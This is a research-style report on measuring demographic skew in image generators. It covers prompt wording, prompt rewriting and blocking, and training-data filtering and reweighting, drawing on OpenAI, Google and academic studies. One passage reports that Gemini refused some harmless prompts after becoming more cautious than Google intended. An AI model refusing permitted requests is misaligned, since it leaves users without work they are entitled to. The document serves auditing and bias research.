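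The skew can also shrink because the model fails to follow the prompt. When the researchers prompted a model in languages it had not been trained on, the gender split came close to chance, but the images no longer matched the job. Indirect prompts may cause a milder form of this problem. MultiFusion needed a median of 122 attempts to produce 100 visible faces with indirect prompts and 109 with direct ones, and the other four models also needed more attempts with indirect prompts. An auditor who finds less skew after rewording a prompt should check that the images still show the intended job.

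### Adding a detail about income

A prompt can leave out race and skin colour but include a detail that the model associates with them. Maurya and colleagues tested this with income by requesting ID-style portraits of people in 210 occupations, each "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". A stricter version of each prompt also specified no makeup, a neutral expression and a plain background. Each of three commercial models made one image per prompt, which gave 2,515 usable portraits in total.

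Changing the income in the prompt from "high" to "low" darkened the average skin tone in all three models. On the ten-step Monk scale, the average rose from 2.88 to 4.42 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 3.52 to 5.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5 Image mini and from 4.26 to 5.06 for xAI's Grok 2 Image. Across the three models, 96.4% of the high-income portraits fell in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69.4% of the low-income ones. The stricter prompts narrowed the gap slightly, but the difference could be due to chance.

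Because the same jobs appear in both conditions, differences between occupations can't explain the gap. Random labelling errors largely cancel out over hundreds of images. A consistent error would be more serious, for instance if the automated labeller assigned darker shades to people in shabbier clothes.

Every prompt in the study includes a phrase about income, so the study can't show whether the high-income phrase lightened the portraits, the low-income phrase darkened them, or both. This matters for ordinary audits, which leave income out of their prompts and may get skin tones close to those in either set of portraits.

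### Searching for the most skewed wording

Most researchers choose their wordings in advance. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, had a program look for neutral-sounding prompts with strong skews. A language model, told not to mention gender, writes a prompt one piece at a time. At each step the program scores many possible continuations and keeps those with the highest value of

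log P(s) + λ log((1/K) Σ pᵢ)

Here, s is the prompt so far, and P(s) is the probability the language model assigns to it, which is higher for natural text. The program starts K images from the prompt, and pᵢ is the probability that image i will show the target gender. A small classifier estimates pᵢ from the image generator's internal activity before the image is finished. Raising λ gives more weight to the skew and less to natural phrasing.

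The researchers produced 100 prompts for each target, removed those that revealed a gender and generated ten images from each of the rest. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce its skews.

| Prompts | Original: men, when men are the target | Original: women, when women are the target | Fine-tuned: men | Fine-tuned: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
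| Standard job prompts, no target | 53% | 47% | 49% | 51% |
| Language model, no target | 69% | 27% | 59% | 36% |
| Language model told to slant the prompts | 85% | 46% | 73% | 41% |
| Automated search | 91% | 66% | 76% | 42% |

In the original model, the search was most useful for finding prompts that produce women. In the fine-tuned version, it did barely better than asking a language model for slanted prompts. On the newer Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it did worse than asking a language model, possibly because the researchers saved computing time by using one unfinished image per candidate instead of ten.

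Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. For artists, the share of men was 58% by default and 79% when the prompt described them as "focusing intently", while 84% were women when it described them as "ethereally beautiful". But some of the published prompts are less neutral than intended. One describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being" and another describes an engineer in a red dress, so the filter may have missed some prompts that revealed the gender.

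*MineTheGap* (2025) reports a similar search and a check with human judges. The judges compared sets of 15 images from a prompt the search had found with sets of 15 from a random prompt. Across 1,200 responses, they consistently rated the random prompt's images as less biased.

Such searches are good at finding failures that a fixed list of templates would miss, even in a model that looks balanced on standard prompts. But because the prompts they find are selected for their skew, the results don't show how the model handles ordinary prompts.

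### Asking for diversity

*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* tests whether asking for diversity in the prompt can remove a skew. For each of five jobs, five models each generated ten images from a plain prompt and ten from a prompt that added "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch; avoid stereotypes". The table averages the published results over the five jobs.

| Model | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity prompt | Distance from 50%, plain | Distance from 50%, diversity |
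|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64% | 72% | 22 points | 30 points |
| Imagen 4 | 58% | 84% | 32 points | 38 points |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 31 points | 30 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 50 points | 36 points |
| Grok 2 Image | 40% | 82% | 50 points | 48 points |

Asking for diversity increased the share of women in every model, but only Stable Diffusion XL Turbo came clearly closer to an even split. Grok 2 Image went from no women to only women among both CEOs and software engineers. Race could change just as much. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo showed every nurse as white for the plain prompt and every nurse as Black for the diversity prompt.

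Much of this is probably because the instruction calls for diversity across a batch, while the paper's sample code requests one image at a time. A model that receives each request separately cannot balance one picture against the next. It can only change the odds for each picture, and here the instruction often changed them so much that every picture in the set showed the opposite group.

Each job's figure is based on about ten images, so small changes mean little. The diversity prompt also specified a single person and a realistic style, which could have affected the result. Each job had its own scene, such as an athlete running in a stadium, so the design can't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the wording.

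### Can a wording effect come from the training data?

In the attorney example, the model may have learned the effect of the wording from its training images, so the example doesn't show that the skew comes from the prompt rather than from the data. Suppose men appear in 70% of the training images captioned as portraits of attorneys and 40% of those captioned as attorneys at work. A model that copied both shares exactly would show a 30-percentage-point difference between the two prompts, and all of that difference would be inherited from the training data.

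The sampling settings could then enlarge the effect. If men and women are equally common in the training images overall, the simplified arithmetic for a guidance factor of 2 turns 70% into about 84% and 40% into about 31%. The gap between the two phrases would grow from 30 points to more than 50, so sampling would add much of the size of a gap whose direction came from the training data. Other wording effects, such as that of the German gender star, may come more from the text encoder. To tell these cases apart, researchers need training captions that resemble each prompt, which outsiders can find only when the data is open.

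Because wording affects the result, a single prompt can support only a narrow claim. A result from "a portrait photo of an attorney" supports a claim about the model's portraits of attorneys, not about its images of attorneys in general. Even several prompt templates may not be enough to test a commercial product, because hidden rewriting can change all of them before they reach the image model.

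It is also unclear how closely test prompts resemble what people type. In all of these wording experiments, researchers wrote the prompts, filled in templates or had a language model generate them, instead of collecting prompts from users. Kolli and colleagues call places and activities some of the most common elements of real prompts, but present no data on this. If they are right, a prompt like "photo of a doctor", which names neither, is unusual.

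Short templates are still better for comparing models or isolating the effect of a single word, because longer prompts introduce more associations at once. But they are a poor basis for estimating what the public sees. That estimate would require a sample of real prompts, weighted by how often each is used, and for most commercial products only the company has the records to produce one.

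## How can prompt rewriting and blocking be told apart from the model's own skew?

In most of the wording experiments, researchers ran the image models themselves, so they knew which prompt each model received. Auditors of a commercial product often don't know, because other programs can rewrite the user's request before it reaches the image model. These programs can also refuse the request or withhold the finished picture.

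### What stands between the user and the model

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes checks at three points. First, a language model checks each request against OpenAI's policies and refuses violations before they reach the image model. A separate monitor then checks all text and images sent to the image tool and can stop the job there, which OpenAI calls input blocking. The same monitor checks the finished picture and can withhold it from the user, which is output blocking. In OpenAI's developer tools, a language model may also revise the prompt before the image model receives it.

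Refusals and input blocking remove whole prompts, so they change which jobs the audit covers. Output blocking removes individual images and can change the share of women among the images for a single job. Rewriting leaves the auditor with a complete set of images, but they illustrate a prompt that the auditor didn't write.

The card doesn't show how often OpenAI blocks ordinary requests. Its figures come from prompts that OpenAI designed to provoke forbidden images. For the larger of the two new models, 77.0% of these prompts led to a safe image, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that the checks missed. OpenAI warns that these rates don't represent normal use, and it doesn't break them down by the gender or race of the people shown.

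A product that blocks few images may still be changing many requests. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode, in which a language model reasons about the request first. In tests with prompts meant to provoke forbidden images, OpenAI found that 22.0% of the images made in the standard mode violated its policies, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. It explains that it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. Some requests that would otherwise be blocked are therefore rewritten, and an auditor who counts only failed requests will miss them.

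DALL·E 3 also had a classifier that flagged "racy" pictures. When it flagged one, the system sent the prompt back to the image model with an instruction to avoid such pictures. OpenAI had noticed that harmless prompts sometimes produced suggestive images, especially of women. If the replacement pictures showed fewer women, this step would have changed the gender count without producing any refusals to log. OpenAI published no figures on whether they did.

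### How rewriting can hide a skew or add one

Suppose an image model draws women in 10% of its pictures of engineers. A language model adds a gender to 80% of the requests, choosing "female" half the time, and the image model always follows the added word. The share of women in the audit is then

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

At 42% women, the added words have nearly hidden the skew. In general, if r is the share of requests to which the language model adds a gender, w is the share of women among those additions, and m is the image model's own share of women, then

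observed = r × w + (1 − r) × m

An auditor who knows r and w can solve the equation for m. If the language model adds a gender to every request, m drops out of the equation, so the images contain no information about the image model's default.

*Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) reports an experiment with 14 job prompts and four images per prompt. With the original prompts, eight jobs produced no women and four produced no men. The researchers then had four language models rewrite the prompts to counter likely biases. After Claude's rewrites, every job had at least one image of the gender that had been rare. That gender was still missing from one job after ChatGPT's rewrites, two after Mistral's and seven after Llama's. A perfectly balanced generator would leave it missing from about one job in 14 by chance, so only the Llama result is clearly skewed.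 An auditor who saw only the images might have attributed the differences to training data, when they came from the choice of rewriting model.

The rewriting models could correct only the skews they predicted. They didn't predict that images of "an emotional person" would be mostly female, so their rewrites varied the person's emotion, age and ethnicity but did little to vary gender. A product with such a rewriting step could look balanced on the well-known stereotypes that auditors tend to test but remain skewed elsewhere.

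Rewriting can also overcorrect. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, DALL·E 3 drew only women as CEOs and software engineers when the prompt included an added request for diversity. An auditor who didn't know about the added words might have concluded that most executives in the training data were women.

Words added about one person can affect other people in the picture. OpenAI tested a concert scene with a female violinist of unstated race and a male guitarist. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but describing him as African had no such effect. So even if a rewriting step names every group equally often, the groups may still appear in unequal shares.

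OpenAI's account of DALL·E 3 also shows that a developer can choose how strong the correction is. In an early trial, most of the people in users' images looked white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to describe people more diversely. OpenAI scored how well the rewritten prompts met its goals, and this change raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. A further rewriting step would have raised it to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI left it out of the first release after weighing performance against speed and user experience, so the people shown in DALL·E 3's pictures depended partly on that trade-off.

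Developers can change these instructions without changing the image model. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an account by Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben of instructions that Leben extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. The instructions told the language model to specify people's gender and ancestry and to give the different ancestries "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone a month later. This evidence is second-hand, and a chatbot can misreport its own instructions. If the account is right, audits from December 2023 and January 2024 could have reached different results on race even though they tested the same image model. The change would also help explain the conflicting audits of DALL·E 3.

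### DALL·E 2 in July 2022

In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique that would make images of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The technique is "applied at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" describes a person without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI gave no starting figure, but it could have been at most about 8%, since the later share can't exceed 100%.

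The announcement didn't explain the technique, but users worked it out with prompts that ended mid-sentence. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research requested "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE". If OpenAI's system had added these words to the end of the prompt, DALL·E 2 would have treated them as the text of the sign.

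Three pictures are a small sample, and people share surprising images more often than dull ones, but the words in these pictures would be a strange coincidence if nothing had been added to the prompts. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley told New Scientist that image generators rarely produce coherent text unless it is in the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the company modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender, with weights based on the world's population.

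Zhang's test can show that a system adds words to prompts, but not how often. It also depends on where the system adds them. A language model that rewrites the whole sentence might give the sign sensible text, or describe the person at the start of the prompt, and the test would miss the rewriting.

The case is close to a natural experiment for anyone trying to infer what a model was trained on. According to OpenAI, the technique worked on the system around the model, so any increase in diversity it caused is not evidence about the images DALL·E 2 was trained on. An auditor who compared images from before and after the change and attributed the increase to better training data would have been wrong.

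The added words may not have affected the images in every audit, though. OpenAI later gave "CEO" as an example of a prompt covered by the technique. Yet in the 2023 audit by Luccioni and colleagues, nearly all of DALL·E 2's images for "CEO" and "director" resembled white men. The researchers might have used a version without the technique, OpenAI might have weakened it, or the added words might have had little effect on the image model. An auditor can't tell from the images alone which explanation is right, so even when a company has said publicly that it rewrites prompts, the auditor can't be sure that rewriting affected a particular set of images.

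### Gemini in February 2024

Google launched image generation in its Gemini app in early February 2024 and paused it for images of people about three weeks later. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes the pictures that led to the pause as historically inaccurate, showing people of various ethnicities in scenes where they didn't belong and often omitting white people.

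In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned Gemini's image feature to show a range of people, because users all over the world might want variety in a picture of football players or of someone walking a dog. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan also distinguished the Gemini app from Imagen 2, the image model behind the feature.

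Imagen 2 is unlikely to have learned to diversify historical people in this way from pictures on the web, and Google's explanation doesn't mention the training data. Viewers could tell that something else had changed the outputs because they could compare the pictures with the historical record. A prompt like "an engineer" has no correct answer to compare against. The same tuning would have produced a mixed set of engineers, and an auditor could easily have attributed the mix to balanced training data.

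The Gemini case is weaker evidence about prompt rewriting than the DALL·E 2 case, because OpenAI confirmed that it added words to prompts, while Google said only that it had "tuned" the feature. That could mean instructions to a language model, extra training or both. Raghavan also wrote that Google didn't want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group, but he did not publish refusal rates by group. If Gemini refused to depict some groups more often than others, the images that users shared would overstate the tuning's effect on who appeared.

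### What happens when researchers remove the system prompt?

Neither company let outsiders switch its changes off. Outsiders can do this with open models, which Park, An and colleagues (2025) used in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* to test the effect of system prompts. Older image generators use a text encoder such as CLIP, which has no instructions to follow. Many newer ones use a language model instead, with a system prompt that might include an instruction to elaborate on colours, quantities and positions. The language model usually passes its internal numbers to the image generator rather than writing out a new prompt, and the system prompt changes those numbers.

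The researchers created 1,024 prompts from 256 occupations, at four levels of detail. The simplest prompts name only the job, such as "a botanist". The next level adds an attribute ("an Asian botanist"), and the third adds an activity ("an Asian botanist is listening to music"). For the last level, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct expanded the plain job prompt into a long description. Each of eight image generators made ten images per prompt with fixed seeds, for a total of 10,240 images per generator. An automated judge labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, and the researchers left out any attribute the prompt specified.

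The researchers scored each model's distance from equal shares across three gender categories, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the usual form of this score, a set with equal numbers of men and women and nobody in the third category gets 0.5, not 0. A score of 0.925 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5.

The four models with a language model (SANA1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) had higher average scores than the four without one (two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-Kontext). The two groups also differ in training data, architecture and developer, any of which could explain the gap, so the comparison doesn't show that the language models caused the extra skew. The ranking also depends slightly on the judge. When GPT-4o labelled the images, FLUX.1-Kontext, which has no language model, scored higher (0.886) than SANA1.5, which has one (0.859).

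Comparing a single model's outputs with and without its system prompt is a much better test, because the training data, the image generator and the seeds stay the same. Park and colleagues did this with two models. They also tested their own method, FairPro, in which the language model identifies which stereotypes a prompt might trigger, then writes a new system prompt for it.

| Model | System prompt | Gender | Age | Ethnicity | Appearance | Average |
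|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Default | 0.925 | 0.978 | 0.826 | 0.878 | 0.902 |
| Qwen-Image | None | 0.917 | 0.966 | 0.809 | 0.866 | 0.890 |
| Qwen-Image | FairPro | 0.816 | 0.958 | 0.741 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| SANA1.5 | Default | 0.906 | 0.946 | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.876 |
| SANA1.5 | None | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.799 | 0.811 | 0.867 |
| SANA1.5 | FairPro | 0.771 | 0.933 | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.790 |

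Without the system prompt, the average score fell by only 0.012 for Qwen-Image and 0.009 for SANA1.5, and SANA1.5's gender score rose. On another set of prompts, both models' gender scores fell and their age scores rose. The paper gives no margins of error, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Without the system prompt, images also matched plain job prompts slightly less well, which could by itself make a skew a little milder.

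The paper concludes that system prompts strongly influence the text representations and that this leads to biased images. The measurements support the first claim better than the second. Without the system prompt, the text representation of a job moved closer to neutral between words such as "man" and "woman", but the people in the images hardly changed. In these two models, most of the skew must come from elsewhere, such as the language model's own associations, the image generator or the data each was trained on.

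A system prompt can still have a large effect. FairPro lowered SANA1.5's gender score from 0.906 to 0.771, roughly a change from a 94–6 split to 84–16. A fixed instruction to be fair raised both models' average scores on the plain job prompts. The default instructions in these models therefore add little skew, but a commercial developer could add or remove much more with different instructions.

The researchers also had the language model turn its internal numbers for neutral job prompts back into text. The text often contained gendered words, and its demographic attributes agreed with those of the images in 64% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would agree by chance. If the text and the images each came out male for 75% of jobs, they would agree 62.5% of the time even if they were unrelated. Even a clear link wouldn't prove that the text stage caused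 the skew, since the language model and the image generator could have learned the same stereotype separately. Park and colleagues call the decoded text a diagnostic probe, not the exact prompt that every model uses.

The longer prompts give more direct evidence that rewriting can add a skew. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct expanded neutral job prompts, it often added words such as "his", "woman" or "late 40s". Naming one attribute also affected others that the prompt didn't mention. For "a female civil engineer", the models often drew white women with blonde hair. A product that adds "female" to balance gender could therefore show more white people.

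### How much can blocking change the count?

Suppose a model draws 1,000 engineers, 400 of them women, and the output filter never blocks a man. For women to make up only 30% of the visible images, the 600 men must be 70% of them. That leaves 857 visible images, of which 257 show women. The filter must have blocked 143 of the 400 women, or about 36%. In general, if g is the share of women the model generates and v is the visible share, the filter must block this fraction of the women:

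1 − [v/(1 − v)] × [(1 − g)/g]

If the filter also blocks some men, it has to block even more women to produce the same result. With 10% of the men blocked, it has to block 42% of the women instead of 36%.

The measured differences in how often filters block women and men are too small to explain a set of engineers that is 90% men. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, tested filters at Google on 40,904 images, more than half of them from prompts intended to cause harm. A filter for sexual content would have blocked 4.8% of the people who looked feminine and 3.1% of those who looked masculine. If it were applied to equal numbers of each, 49.6% of the people left would be women. Blocking on that scale is still unfair to users whose requests fail.

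A safety checker may flag images of women at a higher rate because it is quicker to flag women or because the model draws more sexual images of them. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 36 of 4,614 images, with a higher rate for women, but the researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right. With an open model, an auditor can test this by switching the checker off and having people judge the images it had flagged.

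An auditor can bound the effect of blocked images the same way as for unclear faces. If a fraction f of the images is missing and the share of women among the visible images is v, the share before blocking was between v × (1 − f) and v × (1 − f) + f. With 30% women among the visible images and 2% missing, the original share was between 29.4% and 31.4%, so blocking is too rare to matter.

When many images are missing, the limits are too wide to be useful. *CuRe* (2025), a benchmark of how image generators depict different cultures, reports that DALL·E 3 produced only 33.5% of the requested images in the category "People", compared with 94.75% for architecture, and attributes the losses to safety filters. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 98.8% of the images in "People". If half of the people in the images DALL·E 3 did produce were women, the share of women in a complete set could have been anywhere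 from 17% to 83%. Comparing the two models on these images would partly measure differences between their filters.

### Checks an auditor can run

The simplest check is to send the same prompt through the app and the developer interface (API). OpenAI notes that these two routes to DALL·E 3 sometimes had different safeguards and so could give different results. Some companies also offer two routes within the API. According to xAI's *Image generation*, a language model writes the image prompt when developers use the company's image tool, while a direct endpoint is meant for those who already have "the exact prompt". OpenAI's *Image generation* likewise describes an Image API that generates pictures from a prompt and a Responses API in which image generation is a tool within a conversation.

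The auditor has to use the same image model, settings and dates on both routes, and generate enough images. With 100 images per route and shares near 50%, a difference of up to about 14 percentage points could be chance, and detecting a difference of five points takes nearly 800 images per route. A clear difference shows that something outside the image model affects who appears. Matching results don't rule this out, because both routes may share a hidden step. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* used one API route for each of its two models and treated both as black boxes. Its figure of 94% women for Gemini therefore reflects both the image model and whatever Google's API adds.

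When an API returns the rewritten prompt, as OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes, an auditor should save it with every image. Counting how often these prompts state a gender or race gives r and w in the equation above. The auditor can then estimate m directly from the images whose rewritten prompts leave gender open. In the invented example, only 20 of every 100 images meet that condition, so an auditor who needs 100 usable images of engineers has to generate 500.

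That estimate is still imperfect. The rewriting may have added other words, such as "heartwarming" or "corporate", that shift the gender balance without mentioning gender. The language model may also tend to leave gender open for certain requests, in which case the images made from those prompts are not a random sample. The returned text may not include every instruction the image model received.

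On some products, developers could turn rewriting off. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a setting that did this for its Imagen models, where rewriting was on by default. The API returned the rewritten prompt only when the original had fewer than 30 words, so an auditor who used long scene descriptions would have had no record of it. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* states that developers couldn't disable or customise the rewriting for DALL·E 3 on its Azure service, and that its aims included more diverse images. The API did return the rewritten prompt.

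This test is cleanest on open models. The auditor runs the same weights and seeds with the original prompts and then with the rewritten ones, and makes a similar comparison with and without the system prompt. Any systematic difference must come from the step that changed. But the result applies only to that model and that set of instructions. It can show that rewriting can shift a skew by 20 points, for example, but not that it does so in a closed product.

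Testers should keep a separate log of refusals, with the prompt, time, route and reason for each failure. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini's image models separates three cases. When the model declines, it usually returns a text reply and an ordinary "STOP" code, which a poorly written script might count as a success. When a filter blocks the prompt, the API returns a reason, and when a filter blocks the picture, it returns a code such as "IMAGE_SAFETY". Imagen was less explicit. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* explains that a developer who receives fewer images than requested can infer that a filter blocked the rest.

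An auditor can't tell from failures on neutral prompts who was in the missing pictures. Hao and colleagues suggest comparing the failure rate for a neutral prompt such as "a CEO" with the rate for "a female CEO". An auditor can add "a male CEO" to see whether the filters treat the genders differently. If the male and female prompts both fail 1% of the time, unequal blocking probably doesn't explain a large skew. If the female prompt fails far more often, the word "female" may have triggered the prompt filter, so the auditor should separate blocked prompts from blocked images.

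Auditors have to save all of this when they run the tests, because companies withdraw old models. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on Azure on March 4, 2026, and Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* told developers that all Imagen models would shut down as early as August 17 of that year. If auditors kept only the images from one of these models, nobody can now rerun the audit to find out which prompts the model received.

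## Does filtering the training data create skew?

A developer can also change who appears in generated pictures by removing images from the training set before training starts. Nobody can switch this filtering off in a finished product, because it has already shaped what the model learned. A skew caused by filtering is still inherited from the training data, but the imbalance behind it may not exist on the web, so an auditor who correctly traces the skew to the training data could still be wrong to blame the web.

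### OpenAI's two models

The clearest published test is one OpenAI described in 2022. It had removed violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures it gathered for DALL·E 2. To check the filters, it trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data.

The filtered model generated less explicit imagery, as intended, but it also generated fewer images of women for some prompts. For "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men. OpenAI expected the unfiltered model's skew towards men to come mostly from the training data, but it published no count of the chief executives in that data. The difference between the two models is better evidence of the data's effect, because the prompt and the training settings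 were the same.

OpenAI suggested two reasons why filtering could remove more images of women than of men. Even if the original data contained equal numbers of each, women might appear in sexualised settings more often, so an accurate filter would remove more images of them. The classifiers might also wrongly flag harmless images of women.

Other research supports both ideas. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that harmless search terms such as "Nun" and "Latina" repeatedly brought up sexual images in the LAION-400M dataset. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three common classifiers for sexual content and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. The classifiers also made more errors on younger people and people with lighter skin, so filtering with them could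 change the mix of ages and races in the data too. However, Zawadzka and Głomb compared several image-moderation models in *Architecture Matters* and found two that were stricter with pictures of men.

OpenAI designed its filters to err toward removing harmless images rather than keeping harmful ones, because adding data later is easier than removing what a model has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't violate OpenAI's content policy.

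The filters took only the images as input, so OpenAI could use the captions to check whom the filters had removed. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

### Can these removals explain the missing women?

Suppose the captions mentioned women and men equally often before filtering. The share of women afterwards would be

0.86/(0.86 + 0.94) ≈ 47.8%

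A loss of 2.2 percentage points is far too small to turn a moderate skew towards men into a set of pictures that shows almost only men. If women had made up 40% of the pictures of chief executives, the same removal rates would have reduced their share to 37.9%.

However, the caption counts don't measure how filtering affected pictures of chief executives. The caption of a woman who runs a company probably gives her name and firm, not the word "woman". The filters could have removed a much larger share of the pictures of female chief executives than of the pictures of women in the dataset as a whole.

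A filter can affect one context more than others. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) describes a filter that removed images of children from the training data. The filtered and unfiltered models started from the same weights and were trained on their data in the same order, so the same seed produced similar pictures from both. When the prompt was "mother", people judged the women in the filtered model's pictures to be older. The filter had probably removed many pictures of young mothers because their children were in them. Counting all the women in the dataset might have revealed hardly any change.

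Guidance, the sampling setting that exaggerates a prompt's influence, can then enlarge such a local effect. The table uses the simplified arithmetic for guidance with a factor of 3. It assumes that the unfiltered data contained equal numbers of men and women overall, that 60% of the pictures of chief executives showed men, and that the filters removed 6% of the pictures of men in every part of the data and 14% of the pictures of women overall.

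| Women removed from pictures of chief executives | Men in the remaining pictures | Men drawn with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 60% | 77% |
| 14%, as in the whole dataset | 62% | 79% |
| 44% | 72% | 93% |

Guidance exaggerates only what distinguishes pictures matching the prompt from pictures in general. If the filters remove the same share of women everywhere, the loss affects both, so guidance doesn't enlarge it. Removing a larger share of women from pictures of chief executives does distinguish those pictures, so guidance raises the share of men in them from 72% to 93%. OpenAI didn't publish its sampling settings or the removal rate for chief executives, so these numbers only show that filtering and guidance together could produce the result.

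Chance may also have contributed. OpenAI called its early observations from the two models anecdotal and didn't report how many images it made. If the filtered model really drew men 79% of the time, about 6% of 20-picture sets would contain at most one woman. OpenAI noticed the prompt "a ceo" because the difference was striking, so the filters' typical effect across prompts was probably smaller.

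### How reweighting works

OpenAI kept the filters but gave some of the remaining images more influence in training. Its example was a dataset split evenly between pictures of cats and dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two cats remain for every dog. Counting the training error on each remaining dog picture twice has the same effect as showing it twice, and restores the balance.

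With real data, OpenAI didn't want to list every affected group by hand, so it automated the choice of weights:

1. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a classifier to estimate which dataset an image came from.
2. For each image in the filtered dataset, it divided the estimated probability of the unfiltered source by that of the filtered source.
3. It multiplied the image's training error by the result.

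The weight is therefore

P(unfiltered | image)/P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Such images are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each one that remains after filtering counts as four. In the example with pets, the probability is 60% for a dog and about 43% for a cat. The weights are 1.5 and 0.75, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat.

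The classifier must not be too accurate. If it learned exactly which images the filters remove, it would classify all the remaining images identically and give them the same weight (0.95 if 5% of the data were removed), so the imbalance would persist. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier built on a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad kinds of picture but not predict whether the filters would remove a particular image.

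OpenAI then trained the filtered model further with these weights. On the prompts where OpenAI had found a bias, the model now behaved much more like the unfiltered one. Some improvement on those prompts was likely anyway, because OpenAI had picked them for their bias. Still, the result supports the idea that the mix of training images had caused the two models to differ.

The captions improved too. OpenAI reports that weighting changed the reductions for "man" and "woman" from 14% and 6% to 1% and −1%. But the post had earlier given 14% for "woman" and 6% for "man". OpenAI probably meant to list "woman" first, as The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* does in both places. Either order leaves the two words nearly balanced. If they started with equal shares, "woman" would have 49.5% or 50.5% after weighting.

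Reweighting was meant to undo only the effect of the filters, so a perfectly corrected model would still draw more men than women as chief executives. Reweighting also can't restore the removed pictures. If the filters removed most photographs of women at the beach, the remaining ones would count for more, but the model would learn from fewer different women.

### Looser filters in DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion

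In the October 2023 system card for DALL·E 3, OpenAI explains that it loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and, by its account, reduced the model's bias against drawing women, because the sexual images the old filters removed showed women disproportionately often. The card gives the same two explanations for this overrepresentation as the 2022 post, but no figures from before and after the change.

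The surplus of women in DALL·E 3's early trial might mean that OpenAI had loosened the filters too far, or that the trial users asked for women more often. Without a version trained under the old filters, researchers can't separate the effect of loosening them from the effects of new data, a new model and different prompts.

Stability AI had a similar problem with Stable Diffusion 2.0. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), a filter for adult content had "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the training data, and users found people harder to generate. Stability AI loosened the filter and trained the model further to make version 2.1. It didn't report whether the filter had removed more women than men.

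Gupta and Brown found almost the same overall share of men in versions 1.5 and 2.1. That doesn't show that the filter had no effect, because the two versions also used different text encoders and training data. Comparing 2.0 with 2.1 would isolate the filter's effect better, but not as well as OpenAI's test did, because 2.1 had extra training as well as a looser filter.

### Whom do quality filters remove?

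Safety filters removed about 5% of OpenAI's data, while quality filters can remove most of a dataset. LAION kept only image-text pairs that CLIP scored as a good match. *Who's in and who's out?* tests this kind of filter on CommonPool, the raw collection behind the DataComp dataset. The researchers started with 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores. They then took a sample of the raw data, found about 11,000 pictures with exactly one face, and labeled them using Amazon's Rekognition software.

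Before filtering, 42.1% more of these pictures showed men than women. After filtering, the figure was 63.9%. Women's share of the faces fell from 41.3% to 37.9%. The filter raised the odds that a picture showed a man by about 15%, compared with 9% for the removals in OpenAI's caption counts. A second labelling method, based on CLIP itself, showed a smaller difference, with 25% of the pictures of women and 28% of the pictures of men passing the filter.

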